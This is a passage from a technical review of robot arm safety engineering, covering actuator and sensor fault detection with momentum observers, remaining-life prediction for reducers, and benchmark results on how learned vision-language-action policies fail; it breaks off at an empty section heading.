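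In those 10 milliseconds, a gripper moving at 0.5 m per second travels 5 mm. With a fault of 5 N·m, the residual takes 32 milliseconds to cross the threshold. With a fault of 3 N·m, the residual never crosses it because it levels off at 3 N·m.

The size of a fault can also depend on what the arm is doing. If gravity loads the shoulder with 50 N·m when the arm is level, a 10% loss of torque is a 5 N·m fault. When the arm hangs straight down, the motor needs almost no torque to hold it there, so the same defect produces almost no residual.

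A larger $K$ shortens the delay but lets more noise through. With $K = 50$, the encoder jitter from the earlier example adds about 0.7 N·m to the residual, with occasional peaks three times as high. If such peaks account for half of the 4 N·m threshold, lowering $K$ to 10 would reduce them fivefold and allow a threshold of about 2.5 N·m. The 10 N·m fault would then take 29 milliseconds to detect instead of 10. The 3 N·m fault, which is too small to cross the 4 N·m threshold, would trigger an alarm after 180 milliseconds.

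In their 2005 paper, De Luca and Mattone tested this trade-off on the Pendubot, a small two-link laboratory arm with a motor only on the first joint. They cut the motor's power by 10% for 0.3 seconds while the controller held the joint at a fixed angle. With $K = 50$, the residual reacted quickly but exceeded its threshold several times when nothing was wrong, and a threshold high enough to prevent these false alarms might have missed the fault. They then lowered $K$ to 0.01 and fed the very slow, low-noise residual into a second filter, which reconstructs the fault torque by assuming that it cannot change faster than a set rate. In the same experiment, the second filter promptly showed the start and end of the fault and raised no false alarms.

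De Luca's lecture slides, *Detection and isolation of robot actuator faults*, use a simpler remedy. For the same 10% power loss, the detector reports a fault only after the residual has stayed above its threshold for 0.02 seconds. This prevents brief noise peaks from triggering false alarms, but the wait would triple the detection delay for the 10 N·m fault on the warehouse arm.

### What forces the threshold up

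In *Robot Collisions*, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) set the detection threshold by running the healthy robot through a suitable range of motions, recording the largest residual and adding a safety margin. A single badly modelled motion therefore raises the threshold and makes the detector less sensitive in all the others.

Friction is a large part of the problem because it varies with speed, load and temperature and changes over time. A model fitted to a warm gearbox will be wrong when the gearbox is cold. Payload matters just as much for a robot that handles boxes. A 2 kg box held 1 m from the shoulder adds about 20 N·m, five times the example's threshold. Even if the robot has a recorded weight for each box, an error of 0.4 kg produces a residual of 3.9 N·m at the same distance.

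Posture can also affect a momentum observer's estimate of external force. In *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control*, Chen, Pan and Toker (2026) moved a seven-joint Franka arm along a circular path without it touching anything, first in simulation and then in reality. The estimated force should have been zero. The observer performed well in simulation, but on the real arm its output varied strongly with posture.

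Haddadin and colleagues suggest filtering out the slow part of the residual, since model errors usually change more slowly than an impact does. This helps the detector recognise a sudden blow. It would also hide a motor's loss of torque once that loss became steady, so a fault detector cannot rely on the filtered signal alone.

The comparison with a blow matters because the observer also responds to collisions. A hand pressing on the arm adds an external torque $\tau_{ext}$ to the right-hand side of the equation of motion, in the place where a fault torque would be. The same derivation, with the sign reversed, gives

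$$\dot r = K(\tau_{ext} - r)$$

Haddadin and colleagues describe this as treating a collision like a motor fault, and they report that commercial arms such as the KUKA LBR iiwa and ABB's YuMi have used their methods. When the warehouse robot's arm is fully extended, a 4 N·m threshold at the shoulder corresponds to a 4 N sideways push at the gripper. The observer could therefore detect the blow to the worker's hand in both the drift and glove accidents, but only after contact. During an ordinary handover, a worker who tugs at the box with 10 N produces the same shoulder residual as a 10 N·m motor fault.

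### Finding the part that failed

An alarm is more useful if it shows which part is faulty. Quamar and Nasir call this fault isolation, and they use fault identification to mean determining the fault's type and size. The momentum observer isolates faults well because each joint has its own filter equation. A fault in the elbow motor changes only the elbow's residual, even if the shoulder motor is failing at the same time.

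A collision usually produces a different pattern of residuals. If something strikes the third link of an arm, the force can load the first three joints but none beyond them, so the last joint with a residual indicates the struck link. The patterns sometimes overlap. For example, a blow to the first link affects only the first joint, as does a fault in that joint's motor. Gaz, Cristofaro and De Luca, in *Detection and isolation of actuator faults and collisions*, designed residuals to separate the two kinds of event on a two-link arm with a flexible forearm, and tested them in simulation.

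According to De Luca's slides, a program can detect and isolate at most $N$ faults on an arm with $N$ independent joints if the faults may occur at the same time. A two-joint arm with a two-axis force sensor exceeds this limit because it has four possible faults, one in each motor and one in each sensor channel. If only one fault occurs at a time, a logic table of which residuals respond to which fault can still separate all four. Where even that is impossible, Mattone and De Luca, in *Conditions for Detecting and Isolating Sets of Faults in Nonlinear Systems*, propose isolating a group of faults instead. Narrowing the fault to the elbow motor or its force sensor, for example, still helps a technician.

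Two mechanical faults can be harder to tell apart if they disturb the same equation. *Hybrid Model-Data Fault Diagnosis for Wafer Handler Robots* (van Esch, Ghanipoor and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that moves silicon wafers between stations in chip-making equipment. Its arm can tilt gradually or a drive belt can snap, and both faults enter the model at the same point, so an ordinary residual cannot amplify one and suppress the other. The researchers used a filter to estimate the disturbance over time and trained a classifier to distinguish the two faults by how that estimate behaved. In simulation, this isolated the faults better than a classifier working on the raw signals.

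### Sensor faults

Sensor faults are harder to handle than motor faults because a bad reading enters the calculations of inertia, gravity and friction. Little of the error may reach the residual, as with the warehouse robot's slipped encoder. When the arm points straight up, a 4-degree encoder error makes the calculated gravity torque wrong by $50 \sin 4°$, or 3.5 N·m, which is still below the threshold. When the arm is level, the gravity torque is near its maximum and hardly changes with angle, so the torque error is only $50(1-\cos 4°)$, or 0.12 N·m, even though the same drift puts the gripper 7 cm off target at full stretch. The momentum observer would therefore miss the drift in every posture.

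One established approach uses a bank of observers, each of which estimates the robot arm's motion while leaving out a different sensor. If the shoulder encoder fails, every observer that uses it gives wrong estimates, while the one that leaves it out still agrees with the remaining sensors. In *Second Order Sliding Mode Observers for Fault Detection of Robot Manipulators*, Brambilla, Capisani and colleagues combine a modified bank of this kind for sensor faults with a separate observer for motor faults, assuming a single fault. In *Fault detection for robot manipulators via second order sliding modes*, Capisani and Ferrara tested a related design on a real COMAU industrial arm, again with one fault at a time. They claim to locate the fault exactly only "if possible".

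Another approach rewrites the sensor fault so that it looks like a motor fault. Ebrahimi, Norouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Compensation with Performance Prescription for Robotic Manipulators*, pass the faulty reading $y_f$ through a filter with state $x_v$:

$$y_f = y + Ef, \qquad \dot x_v = -A_v x_v + A_v y_f$$

The matrix $E$ describes which readings the fault $f$ affects, and $A_v$ sets the speed of the filter. The program treats $x_v$ as an extra part of the robot. In the enlarged equations, $f$ drives $x_v$ much as a fault torque drives a joint, so methods for motor faults apply. The team's observer estimates $f$ and recovers the true angle without needing a limit on the fault's size or rate of change. They tested it in simulation on two arms.

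However, rewriting the equations does not add information. Gravity does not load a joint that turns about a vertical axis, so on an arm with a fixed base, the torques are the same whether the joint's encoder is off by 10 degrees or the whole arm is actually turned 10 degrees further. The robot needs another measurement of its position to tell these cases apart, because no calculation based only on the motor commands and joint encoders can do so.

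A camera can provide an independent check on a robot's joint sensors. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) describes a general approach in which the controller keeps one running estimate of the robot's state and calculates each sensor's residual as the difference between its reading and the value that estimate implies. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) tests a learned version on a small real arm, the SO-101. A neural network trained on the healthy arm predicts how the camera's view should change after each command. When the researchers shifted the base joint by 10 degrees without changing the joint readings, the method estimated the shift at 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera's view. Correcting for it reduced the median error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the arm's normal variation between attempts.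 However, the method compared each estimate with healthy operation from the same session, so it would have no reference if an encoder disc had slipped before the session began.

### Learned fault detectors

The review *Fault Types and Diagnostic Methods of Manipulator Robots* lists servo motors, joint bearings and RV reducers, a type of compact gearbox, as the parts most prone to failure. Some faults, such as a small pit in a bearing, may barely change the joint's torque. But the pit produces a faint knock each time a ball rolls over it. The knocks recur at a multiple of the shaft speed that depends on the bearing's dimensions, so they stand out in a vibration recording. Gear damage can also cause a ripple in the motor current, which the drive already measures. *Statistical Feature Engineering for Robot Failure Detection* cites several projects that diagnose RV reducers from motor current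 alone.

A learned detector of this kind is usually a classifier. Engineers record signals from healthy and faulty robots, label each recording and train a program to predict the label. In *Multi-Channel Vibration Signal Analysis for Flexible Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, researchers cut slots 0.8 mm wide into bearing parts from the third joint of a six-joint industrial robot. The labels were healthy, inner-ring damage, outer-ring damage and rolling-element damage. Three of the five vibration channels came from the third joint. The other two came from the base and the neighbouring joint, to help separate the bearing's vibration from the rest of the robot's.

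Hybrid methods keep the physical model and use learning to correct its errors. To estimate contact forces, Chen and colleagues trained a small network on the difference between their observer's output and a real force sensor's readings, then added the network's correction to the observer's output. The network's inputs are the joint angles and speeds, so it can learn how the error varies with posture. Using such a correction for fault detection carries a risk, because a network trained on an arm with a slightly weak motor would learn to compensate for the weakness and so hide it.

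Garcia and colleagues tested a momentum observer combined with a neural-network classifier on a simulated six-joint Kinova arm. They introduced three faults at the second joint: a loss of 2 to 30% of motor torque, extra friction, and vibration. They converted the observer's residuals into images showing the strength of each frequency over time, which the network then classified. In 3,000 test runs, a quarter of them healthy, the network chose the right class 97.17% of the time on average. It missed 3.05% of faults and raised false alarms in 0.19% of healthy runs. A simpler residual, based on motor power and computed without an observer, missed 11.95% of faults and raised false alarms in 6.21% of healthy runs.

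Detection depended heavily on the size of the fault, which the average does not show. When the extra friction was only 2 to 10% of the joint's normal dry friction, the observer version detected half of the faults in slow motions and 78% in fast ones. The simulated arm also differed from its model by the same amount in every run, so the network could have learned the difference, whereas a real arm's friction would keep changing.

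Sensor noise reduced performance far more. The network had been trained on noiseless signals, and when the team added noise of about 1% of the typical value to the recorded speeds, the observer version missed 95% of faults. With noise of 0.01 degrees in the joint angles, the share of missed faults hardly rose, but the network correctly identified only 44% of torque losses, down from 98%, and labelled most of the others as friction. Training on noisy signals might help, but these results give no reason to expect 97% on a real arm.

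The test also did not measure detection delay, because the network classified each ten-second run after it had ended. *FT-WBC* (2026) reports a delay for a legged robot that carries an arm. Its learned module identifies which of the 12 leg motors is faulty. In a sequence with a new fault every second, it settled on the right joint about 0.05 seconds after each fault began. That is fast enough to help a robot keep its balance, but a delay measured on one sequence does not show how many faults the module would miss.

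### Laboratory faults and field faults

Nearly all of these results come from faults that researchers introduced on purpose. The resulting mix of data can be unusual. In *FactoryNet* (2026), a collection of industrial robot data, about 72% of the 10,662 laboratory episodes contain injected faults, which span 27 types. Researchers have little alternative, since waiting for natural faults takes years and creating realistic ones can destroy the robot. Van Esch and colleagues used only simulation for that reason.

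An injected fault is easier to recognise than a natural one because it starts at a known moment, affects a part the researchers chose, and usually occurs alone on a robot otherwise in good condition. A slot machined into a bearing has clean edges, whereas natural damage grows gradually and may come with old grease, a loose bolt and a gearbox that has worn along with the bearing. This gradual growth matters most for predicting wear, but it also makes detection harder, because a threshold or network adjusted to recent data may come to treat early damage as normal. Field records often do not show when a fault began, so engineers cannot accurately measure how long it took to detect.

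Faults are also much rarer in the field, so a larger share of alarms would be false. In the test by Garcia and colleagues, only one or two of nearly 2,200 alarms were false, because three-quarters of the runs contained a fault. A robot in continuous use completes 360 ten-second runs an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.19% would produce about two false alarms every three hours. The fleet of 96 robots described earlier had one hardware incident per 73 robot-hours. If the simulated false-alarm rate carried over to this fleet, technicians would respond to about 50 false alarms for every real incident.

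## Predicting when robot parts will wear out

When damage is gradual, engineers can estimate a part's remaining useful life if they can measure how worn it is and how fast it is wearing. Remaining useful life is the operating time left before the part no longer meets its requirement. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) contrasts this approach, called predictive maintenance, with waiting for a part to fail and with replacing it on a fixed schedule, which often means unnecessary work.

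Estimating a part's remaining life usually starts with a health indicator, a single number that software calculates from sensor signals to track wear. A degradation model then predicts how this number will grow, and the estimated remaining life is the time until the number reaches a chosen limit.

### What wears in a joint

Every joint of the warehouse arm contains a reducer, bearings and a brake that wear out, unlike the neural network that drives the arm. The reducer is a gearbox that turns the motor's fast rotation into slow, strong motion. In the RV reducers used in many industrial robots, rollers put high, repeated stress on a crankshaft, so small pits form in its surface and flakes of metal break off. This damage seriously limits the reducer's accuracy and life, according to *An Investigation of the Contact Fatigue Characteristics of an RV Reducer Crankshaft*. The weak point differs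 between designs. *Intelligent Fault Diagnosis of Industrial Robot Based on Multiclass Mahalanobis-Taguchi System* reports that in one six-axis robot it is a bearing inside the fifth joint's reducer.

A brake lining wears when the brake stops a moving arm. This wear matters more for safety than for accuracy, since brake failures were the largest contributor in the example fault tree. The brake test at the start of each shift could provide a health indicator if it recorded the holding torque instead of just a pass or fail.

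Load strongly affects how long a gear lasts, so operating hours alone are not enough to predict wear. *BiPathCPG* (2026) tested two small gearboxes that swung a 1 kg weight back and forth. At a peak torque of about 8 N·m, both ran for 12 hours with negligible wear. With the weight on a longer lever and a peak torque of about 28 N·m, a gear stripped after 45 minutes in one gearbox and 37 minutes in the other.

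### From signals to a health indicator

Most research on robot wear uses vibration and motor current or torque, according to the review *Equipment health monitoring for industrial robotic arms* (Moore and Sawyer, 2024). As friction in a joint grows, for example, the motor needs more current to turn it. Positioning error is closer to what the robot's owner cares about, but the lasers and cameras for measuring it are hard to use in factories (Galan-Uribe, Amezquita-Sanchez and Morales-Velazquez, 2023, *Supervised Machine-Learning Methodology for Industrial Robot Positional Health*).

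All these signals also change for reasons other than wear. *Modeling Load-, Velocity-, and Temperature-Dependent Transmission Errors of Cycloidal Drives* (2026) treats the angular error of a robot reducer as dependent on load, speed and temperature. The effects of a cold morning or a heavier box can therefore be mistaken for damage. One remedy is to run the same short test routine at intervals and compare the results. Moore and Sawyer did this at three speeds, and they describe a commercial tool from the robot maker ABB that moves each joint in turn and compares its torque with earlier runs. Recording temperature as well helps distinguish a cold joint from a worn one.

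In *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026) built an indicator from normal production data. They had up to three years of records from 21 robots in car manufacturing, five of which had failed. For each joint, their software takes the difference between commanded and measured torque and treats every three successive readings as a point in three-dimensional space. It divides the space into a grid with 100 steps along each axis and records which cells the healthy robot's points fall in. The indicator is the share of the latest 5,000 points that fall outside those cells.

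A useful indicator rises steadily as the part wears. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly consistent trend, the grid method scored 0.61 and the neural networks in the main comparison scored 0.42 to 0.52. The grid method's indicator was less consistent in its value at failure. The published score implies that this value varied between robots with a standard deviation of about 60% of the indicator's average rise, so one alarm limit would not suit the whole fleet. That figure is rough because it is based on only five failures. The method also needs recalibrating whenever someone reprograms the robot. The warehouse arm's motions change with every box, so a fixed test routine would probably suit it better.

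### A model of drift and noise

Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers measure friction in the shoulder reducer and scale it so that 0 means new and 1 means due for replacement. After 400 hours, the reading is 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, and a good reducer should last much longer. At the limit of 1, the reducer may still turn, but it no longer meets its requirement. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, call this a soft failure and warn that the predicted lifetimes depend heavily on where the engineers set the limit.

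A common model for the indicator $X$ is a Wiener process with drift:

$$X(t) = X(0) + \mu t + \sigma W(t)$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average increase per hour, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the random fluctuations. $W(t)$ is a continuous random walk that starts at zero and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ hours. With $\mu = 0.001$ per hour and $\sigma = 0.01$ per square-root hour, the indicator rises by 0.1 on average over 100 hours. The standard deviation of that rise is also 0.1, so the indicator has a 16% chance of ending the period lower than it began.

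A reducer's wear indicator can fall even though the reducer does not repair itself, because measurements fluctuate. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) uses the Wiener process for this reason. The main alternatives, gamma and inverse Gaussian processes, only allow the indicator to rise.

The remaining life is the first-passage time $T$, the time until the indicator first reaches the limit. If $d$ is the distance left, $T$ has an inverse Gaussian distribution with

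$$E[T] = \frac{d}{\mu}, \qquad SD[T] = \sqrt{\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{\mu^3}}$$

The mean is simply distance divided by speed. For the reducer, $d = 0.6$, so

$$E[T] = \frac{0.6}{0.001} = 600 \text{ hours}, \qquad SD[T] = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.0001}{10^{-9}}} \approx 245 \text{ hours}$$

The distribution has a long tail of late failures, so the mean is higher than the median of about 554 hours. The reducer has a 5% chance of reaching the limit within 292 hours and a 5% chance of lasting beyond about 1,060 hours.

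### Choosing a replacement date

If the owner books a technician for hour 600, the reducer has a 58% chance of reaching its limit before the visit. Keeping that risk to 5% requires a visit by hour 292, which leaves about half of the reducer's expected remaining life unused.

Further measurements allow a later maintenance date. If the indicator reaches 0.6 after another 200 hours, the mean remaining life is 400 hours, with a standard deviation of 200 hours. At 0.9, the mean and standard deviation are both 100 hours. The standard deviation falls in hours but rises relative to the mean remaining life, so inspections need to be closer together near the end of the part's life.

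These figures also assume the engineers know the drift. An estimate from this reducer's 400 hours of data has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{400} = 0.0005$ per hour, half the drift. If the drift is one standard error higher, the mean remaining life falls to 400 hours; if it is one standard error lower, the mean rises to 1,200 hours. Engineers can narrow this range by starting from the wear rates of similar robots and updating the estimate as readings arrive.

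A constant-drift model, which forecasts wear as a straight line, also overestimates a part's remaining life if wear accelerates near the end. Clark and colleagues recommend a general path model in most cases. It fits a curve to each part's history and treats the scatter around the curve as error, which makes it easier to include curved trends and changing conditions. They add that the model's predicted range for the failure time can be too narrow when the scatter is large.

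### Changing workloads

Manufacturers already use past loads to plan maintenance. ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance* describes schedules based on which joints of each robot have been overloaded. Forecasting wear also requires an assumption about future loads, which could change if, for example, a warehouse starts shipping heavier boxes.

*Prognostic Framework for Robotic Manipulators Operating Under Dynamic Task Severities* (Mohanty, Dekarske and colleagues, 2024) makes the drift depend on the mix of tasks. In the warehouse example, light boxes might wear the reducer at 0.0005 per hour and heavy ones at 0.0015. An equal mix gives the earlier drift of 0.001 and a mean remaining life of 600 hours. The mean would be 400 hours with only heavy boxes and 1,200 hours with only light ones.

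The team tested the method on 25 simulated two-joint arms and 25 simulated seven-joint arms, which moved payloads of 1 kg and 5 kg. Every 50 tasks, a standard test measured how far the end of the arm was from its target. The model learned typical wear rates from 24 arms and predicted the life of the remaining one. The table compares its average error with that of a model that uses one fixed wear rate. Errors are percentages of the arm's whole life.

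| Simulated arm | Life already used | Error, drift depends on tasks | Error, fixed drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two joints | 30% | 40.5% | 228.5% |
| Two joints | 70% | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| Two joints | 90% | 2.9% | 14.3% |
| Seven joints | 30% | 33.2% | 19.6% |
| Seven joints | 70% | 18.1% | 13.7% |
| Seven joints | 90% | 3.3% | 5.3% |

Accounting for the tasks helped greatly on the two-joint arms. On the seven-joint arms, which are closer to a real robot, the simpler model was more accurate until late in the arms' life. The final errors look small because they are percentages of the whole life. When 10% of the life remains, an error of 2.9% of the whole life is 29% of the time left.

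The simulation favoured the method by making joint friction grow in proportion to payload, much as the model assumes. The failure limits came from the data, as levels that all 25 arms eventually crossed. For the two-joint arms, the limit was a position error of 27 cm, almost four times the overshoot in the drift accident, and a warehouse would have to replace the part long before the error grew that large.

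### Learned predictors

A recurrent network can estimate a part's remaining life without an explicit formula for wear. It processes sensor data in sequence and retains information from earlier readings. The most common type is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Engineers train it on records of parts that ran until they failed, so the true remaining life at every moment is known. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) cites errors below 10% for LSTMs on several benchmarks, including simulated jet engines and laboratory bearings. A basic recurrent network outputs a single number, whereas the Wiener model also gives the spread that a maintenance planner needs.

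Complete records are rare because technicians replace many parts before they fail. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, found a way to learn from fragments. If $V(s_t)$ is the expected remaining life in the current condition $s_t$, then one operating step before failure

$$V(s_t) = 1 + E[V(s_{t+1})]$$

The same relation holds at every earlier step, so a network can learn from two neighbouring stretches of data by making their predictions consistent, even if nobody recorded the failure. Some records must still reach failure to provide an end point for counting back.

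The team used a convolutional network, which reads a fixed window of data, and tested it on four sets of simulated jet-engine records. With complete training records, its average error was 20 to 22% of an engine's life, compared with 22 to 29% for the same network trained in the usual way. It remained more accurate when training used only fragments of the records. These errors are averages over the observed life of each engine, so they can't be compared directly with the figure of under 10% for LSTMs.

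There is much less evidence from robots. In their review, Moore and Sawyer found only one robot life predictor that its developers had validated on real failures. It was an LSTM for robots that move display screens, and the failures were in servo motors.

### Spreading the wear

A robot can also use life estimates to protect its weakest joint. Li, Zeng and Li (2026), in *RUL-Aware RRT\**, modified a motion planner that builds a path from randomly sampled arm positions and prefers paths with a low cost. With their settings, the cost of a small move is

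$$\text{cost} = \sum_j |\Delta q_j| + \sum_j \frac{\gamma_j\,|\Delta q_j|}{RUL_j}$$

$\Delta q_j$ is the rotation of joint $j$, $RUL_j$ is its remaining useful life, and the weight $\gamma_j$ is larger for joints in worse condition. If one joint has 100 units of life left and the others have 1,000, the penalty for turning the weak joint is about 5% higher than for a healthy one. With 10 units left, the penalty is about 60% higher.

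In simulations of a six-joint UR5 arm that started with one such weak joint, the planner completed 48 to 57% more tasks than the ordinary planner before the joint failed. Depending on the assumed wear curve, the count rose from 19 to 28, from 33 to 52, or from 74 to 112. When all joints started healthy, the weakest joint had only 0.5 to 4.1% more life left after 80 tasks than with the ordinary planner.

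The simulation measured wear by joint rotation alone. It would record no wear on a shoulder holding a heavy box in place, and it would count a fast swing with a 5 kg load the same as a slow swing through the same angle with an empty gripper. The method's effect on total wear is unclear because the paper reports both more life consumed and more life left, which cannot both be true for arms that started in the same condition. The method also needs a planner that compares paths, but the warehouse arm's network outputs joint targets directly.

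### Few failures to learn from

Moore and Sawyer tried to produce a failure record themselves. They took a KUKA arm that their centre had already marked as at the end of its useful life, loaded it to its limit and swung one joint back and forth at full speed continuously for 28 weeks. The joint began to leak oil after about 14 weeks but kept working. Near the end, they drained half the oil, ran the joint for three days, drained the rest and ran it for two more. They then crashed the arm into a steel plate on a cast-iron block at increasing speeds until they heard a faint grinding and clicking. The test produced 3,621 recordings, but the arm never failed catastrophically from wear.

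This is reassuring for robot owners but makes it hard to train a predictor. *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics* describes an earlier wear estimator that needed months or years of running to failure under high load to determine each joint's properties. Larger tests are practical for small, identical robots. *The Robotic Multi-Object Focal Plane System of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument* (2022) reports life tests on 78 of the robots that position a telescope instrument's optical fibres, 23 of which ran past a million moves. Those results are of little use for predicting wear in the shoulder of an arm that lifts boxes.

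Models are hard to transfer even between similar industrial arms. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues point out that robot type, payload and task all change the signals, so a network trained on one robot may give wrong results on another. They therefore calibrate each robot on data recorded while it was healthy, but that data contains no failures from which to set a failure threshold.

Some parts fail without usable warning. *Industrial Robot Control System with a Predictive Maintenance Module Using IIoT Technology* lists power supplies alongside servos and gears among the failure-prone parts of robots in car plants. A power supply or motor drive can work normally until an electronic component fails, so there is no trend to extrapolate. In the fleet of 96 robots described earlier, most incidents started with a computer or the network, where a gearbox forecast would not have helped. The warehouse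 robot's owner can schedule the reducer's replacement, but the robot has to rely on its fault detector and protective stop if the drive suddenly short-circuits.

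## How learned control policies fail

Researchers study the failures of learned policies mainly in simulation, where they can change one thing at a time, and less often by labelling failed attempts on real robot arms.

### Unfamiliar scenes

A policy's output in situations that the demonstrations do not cover depends on how the network generalises. If a technician fits the warehouse robot with a new mount that points the camera 5 degrees further left, a box 1.5 m away will appear in the image where a box 13 cm further right used to appear. A policy that has learned to link image positions to arm motions may then reach 13 cm too far to the right, even though the camera and the arm both work.

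Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which leading VLAs now succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered these tasks in seven ways. One of the models tested, π0, succeeded 94.2% of the time on the original tasks. Newer policies perform much better on the altered tasks. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a VLA that expresses its motions in a local frame of reference instead of a fixed one. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world-action model, a related type of policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. The table gives success rates in percent.

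| What changed | π0, tested in 2025 | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 15.8 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6 | 66.0 | 96.2 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 82.1 | 58.4 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 98.3 | 86.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 80.1 | 91.2 |

The two newer policies have different weak points, so a policy with a good average may still do poorly under the changes that occur in a particular warehouse. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent VLA, without extra training, succeeded in 96.75% of standard rollouts and 80.03% of rollouts across all 10,030 altered versions.

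Fei and colleagues found that moving the target object hurt the performance of several models more than adding distracting objects did. They concluded that the models had partly memorised where objects belong. Some models tolerated poor lighting because they had a second camera on the wrist. Three of these still succeeded in 43 to 67% of rollouts with the main camera blacked out.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 disturbances, including blurred images, delayed commands and noisy position readings. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Hiding 10–40% of the image did the most harm, cutting success rates to about a third of normal on average. Under strong motion blur, π0.5, a successor to π0, almost never succeeded. Another policy lost about a third of its successes whether the blur was mild or strong. Because that loss did not grow with the blur, part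 of it may have come from something else in the test.

Real surroundings often change in several ways at once. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models while adding changes cumulatively over five levels. The best model, π0.5, succeeded 65.2% of the time when objects had moved slightly. Its success rate fell to 36.0% when the objects were also rearranged, and to 18.0% when their appearance and the wording of the instructions changed too. The policies had only 10% more time than a human operator needed. Allowing more time helped, but the gains levelled off at about 30% extra.

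Results on real robots vary just as widely. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports 92.5% success on short tasks the policy had trained on and 82.5% on long tasks with unfamiliar objects, though the second figure includes partial credit for completed steps. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks on a cheap arm. The model succeeded in 95% of attempts to move a pen and 10% of attempts to sort blocks by colour.

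### Errors that lead to more errors

Agia notes that a learned policy's mistakes can compound. For example, if the gripper nudges a box and turns it sideways, the resulting view may not appear in any demonstration, because the human operators rarely knocked boxes over.

Ross and Bagnell analysed this effect in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a policy makes $T$ decisions and chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ in any situation the demonstrations cover. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot outside those situations and every later decision is wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ then produces $T-t+1$ wrong decisions, so the expected total is at most

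$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

This limit grows roughly with the square of the task's length. The warehouse policy makes a decision every 0.4 seconds. With an illustrative $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the limit is 0.33 wrong decisions for a 10-second task and 1.28 for a 20-second task, almost four times as many.

The result assumes that $\varepsilon$ describes performance in the demonstrator's situations and that the penalty for each wrong decision is bounded. It also allows for the possibility that the robot never recovers from a mistake. If the policy always gets back on course within $u$ decisions, the bound is about $u\varepsilon T$, which grows linearly with $T$. The probability of making any mistake is also at most $\varepsilon T$, so the quadratic growth applies to the time the robot spends off course, during which the arm keeps moving near the worker.

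Current policies sometimes recover from errors. In tests by Yu and Qiu, π0.5 recovered from 8 of 26 errors and a smaller VLA from 1 of 31. Wang and colleagues found that success fell to near zero for almost all models on tasks with three or more steps, which they attribute to compounding errors. But much of that fall could occur even if an error in one step had no effect on the next, because every step must succeed. A policy that completes each step 30% of the time would then complete three in a row less than 3% of the time.

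The usual remedy is to add training data from situations the policy itself gets into. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded a person taking over from π0.5 in simulation just as it was failing, and trained the policy on 2,320 successful rescues. On the three easiest of five levels, the retrained policy recovered from new failures 29.4 percentage points more often than a copy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. But from a normal start, across all five levels, it succeeded 30 points less often than the original policy. Mixing ordinary demonstrations into the training reduced that loss to 16.5 points, but the policy then recovered from fewer failures.

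### Several valid actions

Demonstrations often contain more than one good way to do a task. Suppose a post stands between the gripper and a box, and half the operators passed 10 cm to its left and half 10 cm to its right. A network trained to minimise the average squared error would steer midway between the two paths and hit the post.

Many current VLAs avoid this averaging by sampling one motion from a learned distribution. However, they sample again for every chunk, so if one chunk heads left and the next heads right, the arm may move back and forth in front of the post or hit it while changing course.

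*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) shows disagreement between successive plans on a real robot. In a successful rollout with blocks, each new plan from π0.5 mostly matched the unused part of the previous one. In a failed rollout, successive plans for the gripper's position diverged substantially. Divergence alone does not identify the cause, since an unfamiliar scene can also produce inconsistent plans. Policies also sometimes change plans during successful runs.

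### Ignored and misread instructions

If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, a network can learn that task without using the instruction. When Fei and colleagues changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, the models still tended to reach for the soup. On one group of tasks, one model did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one.

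Policies can also choose the wrong object even when they use the instruction. In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) trained VLAs on a real arm to follow spatial descriptions such as "the third object from the left". Three policies succeeded in 67.5–73.3% of attempts with combinations of objects and descriptions from training, but in only 40.7–52.0% with new combinations of familiar objects and descriptions. When the researchers named the target directly in some of the same scenes, success rose to 81.7–89.2%, so the policies could usually carry out the motion once they had the right target.

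The same policies rarely detected impossible requests. In 120 trials, the instruction described a position or an object state that matched nothing on the table, and the arm moved every time. A warehouse robot with this weakness would still reach for something if asked for the third box on a shelf that holds two.

Extra words in an instruction can also make a policy fail. When Chen and colleagues added a distracting clause, two of the seven policies they tested almost never succeeded, and the other five kept about 60 to 73% of their normal success rate. Policies can also misread what to do when given a sequence of tasks. In *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed all 20 trials of this kind. In 12 it did the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong moment, and in 8 it went for the wrong target.

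### Getting stuck

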